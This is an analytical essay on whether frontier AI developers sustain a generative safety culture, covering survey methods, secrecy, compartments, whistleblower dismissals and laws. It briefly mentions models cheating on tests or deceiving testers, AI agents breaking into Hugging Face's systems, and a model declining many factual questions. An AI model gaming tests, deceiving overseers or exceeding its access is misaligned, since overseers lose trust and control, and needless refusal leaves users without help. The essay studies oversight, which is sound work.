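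DORA also tests more than a hundred links for each report. If none of a hundred links were real, about five would still pass the significance test. DORA acknowledges this and tries to repeat its findings every year. Repetition is a good way to rule out chance results, because a false result has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing the test three years running. It does not correct for respondents' mood, which affects the ratings in the same way every year.

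The people who produce the surveys have commercial interests. Puppet Labs sold software that automated server management, and its report recommended automation. In 2016 Forsgren was chief executive of DORA, then an independent company, and she ended her slides by inviting the audience to sign up for a paper on return on investment. DORA now belongs to Google, which sells cloud computing, and in the 2022 report people who used the cloud were 14 per cent more likely to exceed their organization's goals. In the TechBeacon article, the researchers call the published reports "marketing reports" but say they design the research to stand up to academic review.

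Some of DORA's findings do not suit its sponsors. In 2023 it reported that using a public cloud was associated with substantially worse software delivery unless teams took advantage of the cloud's flexibility. DORA also publishes its questions, corrections and unexpected results. Critics can have commercial interests too, since companies that sell tools for measuring programmers' work from system logs gain customers if managers stop trusting surveys. An interest on either side is a reason to check the method. The published questions make this easier, but outsiders would need the individual responses to repeat the analysis.

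### Profit and speed are not safety

In these surveys, organizational performance covers customers, profit, efficiency and quality. Software delivery performance covers how quickly a team changes its software and how often a change goes wrong. None of the surveys' outcomes is an accident, an injury or any other harm to the public. A failed change that prevents a hospital from opening its patient records counts as one failure, and so does a change that makes a shop's website show the wrong color.

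DORA came closest to measuring harm in 2022, when it asked people how likely they thought a security breach or a complete outage was in the next 12 months. People in high-performing organizations were less likely to expect a major error. DORA fairly describes this as a more positive outlook, since the survey measured expectations and not events. Such expectations can be wrong, as those of NASA managers were about foam strikes before the Columbia accident.

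A company can get good business results even when its people don't feel in control of their software. Respondents in the Retiring group reported the best organizational performance of the four groups, but they also felt the most susceptible to errors and spent the most time on unplanned work. A high score for organizational performance could therefore mislead someone trying to judge whether a company handles danger well.

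A company with many software teams could run a more relevant test on itself. In January, it could collect the six ratings from every member of each team. Its monitoring systems would then count serious outages until December, and engineers from outside the team, who don't know its score, would grade each outage by its effect on users. This would measure culture before the outcome and prevent a respondent's mood from affecting both measures. Teams that run complicated systems have more outages whatever their culture, so the company would also have to compare each team with its own record in earlier years.

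## Whether secrecy and competition rule out generative information flow

DORA's six statements do not mention secrecy, but a frontier AI developer has strong reasons to hide some of its work from rivals, and sometimes from its own employees. If generative information flow requires people to share everything, such a company cannot have it, even if its managers treat messengers well.

### The case for incompatibility

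According to this argument, information in a generative organization goes to whoever needs it. Compartmentalization limits information inside an organization to those judged to need it, but the people making that judgement cannot foresee every need. So a compartmentalized organization will sometimes keep information from people who need it, and to that extent will fall short of the generative type.

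The premise about foresight is hardest to deny for information about an anomaly, because nobody can yet say whom the anomaly affects. If people who need the information are left outside the compartment, they cannot correct the mistake by asking, because they do not know there is anything to ask about. Small chances of error also add up. Suppose a fault matters to ten teams, and a security officer has an independent 95 per cent chance of recognizing each team's need to hear about it. The chance that all ten teams hear is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

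Still, information goes astray in every organization, including those Westrum admires, so such failures do not by themselves show that compartments rule out generative flow. They would also have to be frequent or serious, and too hard to repair quickly, which depends on the organization.

Westrum's definition is also compatible with some secrecy, because it depends on what the receiver needs and does not require openness to the public. A bus driver can do the job well without seeing the payroll. In his 2004 paper, Westrum wrote that the question guiding communication in a generative organization is "who needs the information now?" Taken literally, an intelligence agency's "need to know" rule is based on the same question. But in a generative organization the person with the information looks for people who could use it, while under a need-to-know rule the person without it has to establish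 a need. An official who refuses such a request usually runs less risk than one who agrees.

The word "secrecy" also covers several practices. A bus company that hides its bid for a new route from a competitor is keeping a secret from outsiders. If its managers tell only two mechanics about a new brake design, they are restricting information within the company. If they know that the brakes are failing and tell nobody who could take the buses off the road, they are withholding bad news. Only this last practice contradicts generative flow by definition, and it can happen without any security rules.

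### Open laboratories behind a fence

Westrum calls China Lake, a laboratory that did classified work for the US Navy, "a prime example of a generative system". He described how the laboratory worked in "Sidewinder" (*Invention & Technology*, 1989), which he wrote with Howard Wilcox. Wilcox had helped design the missile and later ran the project. Naval officers commanded the laboratory, and civilians directed its technical work. It had the staff and equipment to take a weapon from the first sketch to initial production, so the people who designed a part worked near the people who tested it.

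William McLean, the physicist who conceived the Sidewinder missile, listened to anyone's ideas and preferred to settle arguments with a test. He wanted rectangular fins because they were simple, but his aerodynamicist, Lee Jagiello, eventually persuaded him to sweep back their front edges. A technician, Sidney Crockett, worked out how to stop the missile from rolling too fast. Another colleague built a device that turned the radio signals from a test flight into a readable chart in under an hour. The team sometimes built a part one day and learned how it performed the next.

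More than a dozen shots had failed by September 1953. Wilcox then had the team prepare two identical missiles and fire one. The chart suggested that some retaining pins had broken during acceleration, so the team fitted stronger pins to the second missile, which passed within six inches of its target. In the terms of Westrum's table, failure led to inquiry and novelty was implemented, even though outsiders could not enter the site freely.

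The location helped, because staff lived together in the desert and discussed the missile over back fences and at cocktail parties, where few outsiders could overhear. A software company in a big city lacks this protection, since its employees mix with people from rival firms and may soon be working for them. It will be more tempted to restrict the flow of information among its own staff.

China Lake also kept secrets from its superiors. McLean's team disguised its unrequested missile as "Local Fuze Project 602" and later "Feasibility Study 567". A company could hide a dangerous project from its board or a regulator in the same way. Westrum's table has no row for what an organization tells the people who are supposed to control it.

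Wilcox was hardly a neutral witness, and China Lake may have been exceptional. According to a review of Westrum's book *Sidewinder* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Westrum argues that the laboratory was unique in the US government at the time. This one case shows that generative flow and military secrecy can coexist, but not that they often do.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is a second case. Censors read the scientists' mail, and the Army planned one fence around the technical area and another around the town. Inside, rank counted for little in arguments about physics. *Los Alamos From Below* describes how Hans Bethe, a senior physicist, tried out ideas on Feynman, who had only just received his doctorate. Feynman told Bethe he was crazy, Bethe explained why he was not, and Feynman became a group leader. At meetings of the whole staff, Feynman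 complained that anyone could open the cabinets containing the bomb's secrets, and the laboratory later bought better ones.

Even at Los Alamos, young technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, until Robert Oppenheimer, the director, got permission for Feynman to tell them. Their output then rose from three problems in nine months to nine in three months. Part of the gain came from better ways of running the machines, but Feynman says the technicians began to invent these once they understood the work. He told the story decades later, as comedy, so his figures may overstate the benefit of openness.

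Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked under Bethe at Los Alamos, was passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter limits on sharing information within the laboratory would probably have left him with less to pass on, but they might also have delayed the bomb, and there is no way to know which would have done more harm.

### When the gatekeepers do not know enough

At Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that separated uranium for the bomb, the Army did use compartments. Its policy was to keep information about the weapon at Los Alamos, and most people at the plant did not know what they were making. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the uranium, but the staff never got the measurements right. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. He noticed workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way.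 They saw no reason not to, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

The Army had considered this danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and reckoned that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and slow neutrons are much more effective. By Feynman's account, a hundredth of the amount could be enough in water to start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The officers who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know were unaware of this effect, which was the reason the plant needed the information. The case illustrates the argument's premise about foresight, because the officers could have been conscientious and still got it wrong.

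Feynman then inspected the plant and found the situation worse than Segrè had thought. Segrè had seen many boxes in one room but had missed others stacked on the far side of the same wall. Before Feynman met with the plant's managers and technical staff, a lieutenant told him that a colonel wanted him to tell them what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules without understanding them. Oppenheimer had also authorized him to say that Los Alamos would otherwise take no responsibility for the plant's safety. Chemjobber (2013), a chemist's blog, notes with relief that Oak Ridge listened.

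Feynman had a point that safety rules are hard to apply without knowing the reasons for them. Someone who knows only that boxes of uranium must stand a certain distance apart may measure the distance within each room, while someone who knows that neutrons pass through walls will also check the next room. But the Army could explain this to the staff at Oak Ridge without abandoning secrecy. They needed to know how uranium behaves in water, and the Army could tell them that while keeping secret how the bomb worked.

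The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that government agencies habitually shared information with one another on a need-to-know basis. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa, and in March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not ask for the two men to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. In its 2004 report, the Commission objected that need-to-know rules rest on the assumption that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It added that staff risked punishment for sharing information and had little to gain from it.

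Need-to-know rules do not explain every failure the 9/11 Commission found. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. When FBI agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, that August, they had not seen the warning. Both offices belonged to the same agency, and neglect could explain why the warning did not reach Minneapolis. Wider sharing also carries a risk of leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables that the government had made more widely available after the attacks, and gave them to WikiLeaks.

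### What AI developers keep secret, and from whom

Frontier AI developers have three main reasons for secrecy, and these justify different restrictions. One is to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This justifies limiting who can access the weights, but not who can be told that the model deceives its testers, since nobody can rebuild a model from a description of its faults.

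Trade secrets are a harder case, because engineers may have to reveal a new training method to explain a fault it caused. The third reason for secrecy is misuse. People could use a reliable way around a model's safeguards to do harm, so it makes sense to share the details only with those who can fix the weakness. But those people may work on several products, and one team's discovery may apply to all of them.

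The most detailed public reports of compartments are about OpenAI, and other developers may set theirs up differently. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could work only on projects they had been specifically cleared for, a practice known as "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

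SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) shows that these accounts all go back to one newspaper report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI reportedly sped up the tightening after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. According to Design & Reuse, OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any single incident and described the changes as part of its investment in privacy and security.

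If the reports are right, OpenAI's tents affected cooperation and bridging. An engineer who had seen an older model cheat on its tests would have needed clearance before discussing it with the o1 team. The reports are not evidence that managers punished or ignored anyone who brought bad news. The effect on safety depends largely on whether the people who test models for danger had clearance, how early they got it, and whether they could discuss their findings with testers in other tents.

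Anthropic, by contrast, has a reputation for open internal discussion. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei, the chief executive, shared his thoughts openly with staff on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and trusted them to keep what he wrote private. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* describes long posts on strategy that drew equally long replies and left a running record of the company's debates. Such openness should raise what Westrum calls awareness.

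In March 2026 someone leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US military over how the military could use its models. People familiar with the matter said the memo encouraged the administration to carry out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei apologized. Albergotti thinks Amodei is learning that he no longer runs a research organization.

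This kind of openness becomes harder to sustain as an organization grows. If each reader of an internal memo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent with 50 readers and about 95 per cent with 3,000. A chief executive who knows this will write more cautiously or to fewer people, even if he would like everyone to understand the situation. Keeping secrets from outsiders can therefore restrict what employees are told. But the memo was about politics, and a leader can stop sharing opinions of the president without making it harder for an engineer to report a fault.

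Staff at both companies evidently know a lot about the dangers of their unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them want the most capable models to stay inside the companies, and others want training of new models to stop. Several employees at frontier AI companies said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People who talk to a reporter are not a random sample of the staff. Still, their complaint is about how executives judge the information, which more sharing between teams would not necessarily change.

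#### Outsiders who need to know

Secrecy towards outsiders is harmless to information flow only if no outsider needs the information. Government inspectors and independent evaluators need it because they may find dangers that the company has missed or would prefer not to see. Customers and independent researchers also find faults in models they can use, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal use loses these messengers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

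OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models, took part in the four-month pilot and said OpenAI had narrowed it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

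Employee-level access may also be less useful to an evaluator than it sounds, because in a company with tents (closed project compartments), most employees cannot see most projects. An evaluator would need to know which compartments exist before asking to enter them. Unofficial contacts are risky for staff. CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator. Confidentiality agreements may discourage others from speaking to outsiders.

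### What competition adds

Competition gives companies a reason to keep secrets, and it also makes bad news more damaging. A fault that delays a release by a month hurts a company much more if a rival is about to launch. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security.

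Haste can block information even when managers want to hear it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. If a tester finds an anomaly on the last day, nobody may have time to investigate it. That month OpenAI also published a version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly. Under a rule like this, one company's attitude to risk can influence how another company's managers respond to a warning.

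Competition for staff, by contrast, can protect people who speak up. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that top AI researchers are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers. Researchers at OpenAI openly criticized a political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had funded, and Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. A manager who punishes such a messenger may lose that person to a rival. But this protection depends on a researcher's market value, so it may do little for a contractor or a junior tester who notices something wrong.

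#### Warning a rival

Information about a fault can also be useful to a competitor. If one bus company finds that a certain make of brake fails in the cold, every company using that brake needs to know, but the company that found the fault might prefer that its rivals' buses break down. Warnings can get lost between organizations even without such a motive, as the ATR case showed.

AI developers have set up some channels for such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The exchanges are confidential, which may encourage companies to be frank but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they share embarrassing information,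 or share it in time.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misbehaviour, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. Rivals can therefore share some bad news even during a dispute. However, the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have prevented a dangerous release.

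Government testers could pass warnings between rival AI companies without the companies having to talk to each other. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested models from more than one company, so they are well placed to notice a weakness that several models share. But they too have to protect trade secrets, and a warning with the confidential details removed may be too vague to act on.

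Antitrust law also limits what companies can share with rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Describing a security flaw to a rival is fairly safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Telling a rival about prices or release dates, or agreeing with one to delay a product, is much riskier.

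A good motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, and rejected its defence that competition would lead to unsafe structures. The ruling matters because OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". Companies that privately agreed to slow down would run a larger legal risk than companies that only exchanged test results, unless a government required or authorized the agreement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* devotes a section to publishing the details of incidents, which is legally simpler because rivals learn only what everyone else learns.

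### Where secrecy and the table collide

The three kinds of secrecy conflict with different rows of Westrum's table.

| Row | Secrecy towards outsiders | Compartments inside the company | Silence about bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | No conflict if the mission requires it | Conflict if guarding information becomes more important than the task | Conflict, since something else has come before the mission |
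| Cooperation | Limits cooperation with other companies | Limits cooperation between teams | Conflict once other teams depend on the missing facts |
| Messengers | Conflict if only an outsider would act | Conflict if messengers cannot reach anyone with both clearance and authority | Direct conflict |
| Responsibilities | Little conflict inside the company | Tends to narrow them | People carry risks they do not know about |
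| Bridging | Limits contact with outsiders | Direct conflict | Conflict if people avoid the subject across departments |
| Failure | Staff can investigate, but outsiders cannot check | Inquiry may stop at the edge of the compartment | Prevents inquiry |
| Novelty | Little conflict inside the company | Fewer people can contribute ideas | Little direct conflict |

Secrecy towards outsiders is therefore the easiest kind to combine with a generative culture, as China Lake and Los Alamos did, provided that someone outside can still see enough to check the company's judgement. Compartments conflict most clearly with bridging between teams, and they also narrow people's responsibilities, but they don't have to silence messengers. A developer could clear a few safety staff for every project, have them look for recurring faults, and let them describe a fault to other teams without revealing the method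 behind it. These staff would still need the foresight to recognize who needs a warning, but they would know more than the officers at Oak Ridge did.

An outsider could test whether such an arrangement works by picking several serious faults found in one compartment and checking how many days passed before every other team with the same problem heard about them. A company could show an auditor those dates without revealing how it trains its models.

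## How AI developers have treated employees who raise concerns

An engineer who finds a fault in a model may be free to discuss it with every colleague but still risk losing a job or valuable shares by mentioning it to anyone outside the company. Outsiders can look at a company's written policy on employees who raise concerns, at cases where it punished one, and at cases where a report changed a decision. Policies are the easiest to find, but they are weak evidence of how a company behaves. NASA had posters urging staff to speak up when its engineer Rodney Rocha decided not to send an e-mail he had written about the space shuttle Columbia. When punishments reach the press, the company and the employee tend to give different reasons for them. The best sign of a generative organization is a manager who hears a warning and changes course, but hardly anyone outside the company will know that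 it happened.

### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its long-term safety team, for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had written a memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. After a serious security incident he shared it with some board members, and OpenAI formally warned him for doing so. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive first. He says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might be more lenient with an employee who shared the same document but had not complained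 to the board.

The following month Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

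Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Such a threat can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries it out, so OpenAI's restraint is weak evidence that the threat silenced no one.

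In July, whistleblowers took the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they complained that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and had required them to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI's policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

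Aschenbrenner's former team lost both its leaders in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left without criticizing it. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company moved the team's remaining members to other groups. By Kokotajlo's count, about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety were gone by August. Leike objected mainly to OpenAI's priorities. His superiors apparently knew his view and decided otherwise, so better information flow would not have changed their decision.

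On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
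- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when to publish confidential information. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline.

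All four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, the only signatory then working at Google DeepMind, used his name and was still leading a research team there a year later. One person is far too few to support a comparison of the two companies.

### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

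A larger dispute began on 1 October, when the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked METR, an independent research group, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

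The three give different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*).

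Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations against them in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Wang had received access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department left it in place. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been asking other companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's newest models to the press.

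OpenAI said it had found a "pattern of misconduct" by three safety researchers it fired that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). According to a letter by twenty House Democrats, summarized in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

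OpenAI's denial is compatible with much of what the researchers describe. The company could have fired Korbak for how he spoke to METR rather than for what he told it. Support for slowing AI development can't be the whole explanation either, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for "pacing the frontier". But these distinctions are of little use to colleagues wondering whether to call an evaluator if they don't know what is allowed. If staff learn what leaders want by seeing whom they punish, as Westrum thinks, an unexplained dismissal can silence people even if the company had a good reason for it.

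### Anthropic

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. He said that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing them, and that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Anthropic made the change after OpenAI's terms had caused a scandal, but had not faced a similar public dispute itself.

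*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both companies resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not identify a particular decision, so little in his letter can be checked.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his warning about the race to build more powerful AI received more than 100 million views within days. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. Coxon said in the interview that people under pressure to race have to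 cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Coxon resigned, so his is not a case of punishment. How his managers responded to his concerns before he left would be more informative, but a resignation letter can give only one side of that. Hubinger's reply is a useful sign of openness, because a senior employee who agrees with a critic in front of millions of people presumably expects to keep his job. It does not show that Anthropic changed anything in response to the criticism.

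### Google, Meta and xAI

In an early case, in December 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff. She objected, set conditions for staying, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately, but she says it fired her. A senior executive said the paper had ignored relevant research. Two months later Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said the company had behaved responsibly.

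Meta's best-known critic, Sarah Wynn-Williams, is a former policy director who published a book about the company in March 2025. Her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which Meta used to persuade an arbitrator to stop her from promoting the book. She nevertheless told a Senate subcommittee the next month that Meta had helped China develop AI. Meta called her testimony false.

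Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI in February 2025 after posting his personal ranking of AI models for coding, which placed the company's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because it considered the post confidential information.

The employers of Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, De Kraker and the three researchers fired in 2026 said they objected to how each person had handled information. Such objections are partly unavoidable, since anyone who shares a warning outside a team or company also shares information. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages can't tell whether a company is enforcing a reasonable rule or using it as an excuse.

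### What the written policies cover

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier AI developer to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a group that campaigns for such policies. OpenAI published the policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and an expanded version in January 2026. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) describes the expanded version as the most comprehensive policy of any frontier developer.

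OpenAI's (2026) policy allows staff, contractors and interns to report both misconduct and "AI safety concerns", which include dangers that break no rule. They can go to their managers, the compliance team or an anonymous line, and OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for handling safety concerns and does not formally investigate them.

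That check is close to a test of information flow, and it would have helped before the Challenger launch. But it can end with the conclusion that the right executives heard the warning and overruled it. The procedure then offers no further step to an employee who thinks the executives are wrong.

The policy also leaves an important gap for staff who work with outsiders. Staff may report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first, but the list of outside authorities does not include independent evaluators or journalists. OpenAI treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties and unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. An employee whose job includes speaking frankly with METR therefore needs someone to have defined what "authorized" means. Korbak and colleagues wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

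Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for staff to raise concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and employees with concerns that don't involve a breach have to use the other two channels. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing policy was not public, but it has since published the part about the scaling policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed Anthropic's promise of internal and external compliance reviews, but said it did not know what the reviewers would measure.

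xAI also reported a private policy in July 2025. Its stated reason for not publishing was that the policy applied only to xAI employees, as the Future of Life Institute recorded. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one either by then, although Google and Meta both have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. Such codes are written for offences like fraud and harassment, and a researcher who finds that a model behaves strangely may not recognize the problem in them.

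None of this shows how often staff use the channels or what happens when they do. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures. A count alone would be hard to interpret, like the error reports in Edmondson's hospitals. A company could publish the number of reports along with how long it took to answer them and how many changed a plan, without revealing technical details.

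### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

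The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In May 2025, US senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would give dismissed workers a right to reinstatement and double back pay.

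| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a work connection, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
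| Main gap | Contractors, most other employees, and smaller dangers | Dangers that break no rule | Disclosures to the press |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who notices an anomaly rarely has an estimate of how much harm it could cause. The law also protects only employees in certain jobs. Wang and Korbak would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pre-training, might not have. Nor does the law protect conversations with outside evaluators, which were at least part of the dispute at OpenAI. The proposed federal act would have fitted Aschenbrenner's memo unusually well, since he was warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's secrets.

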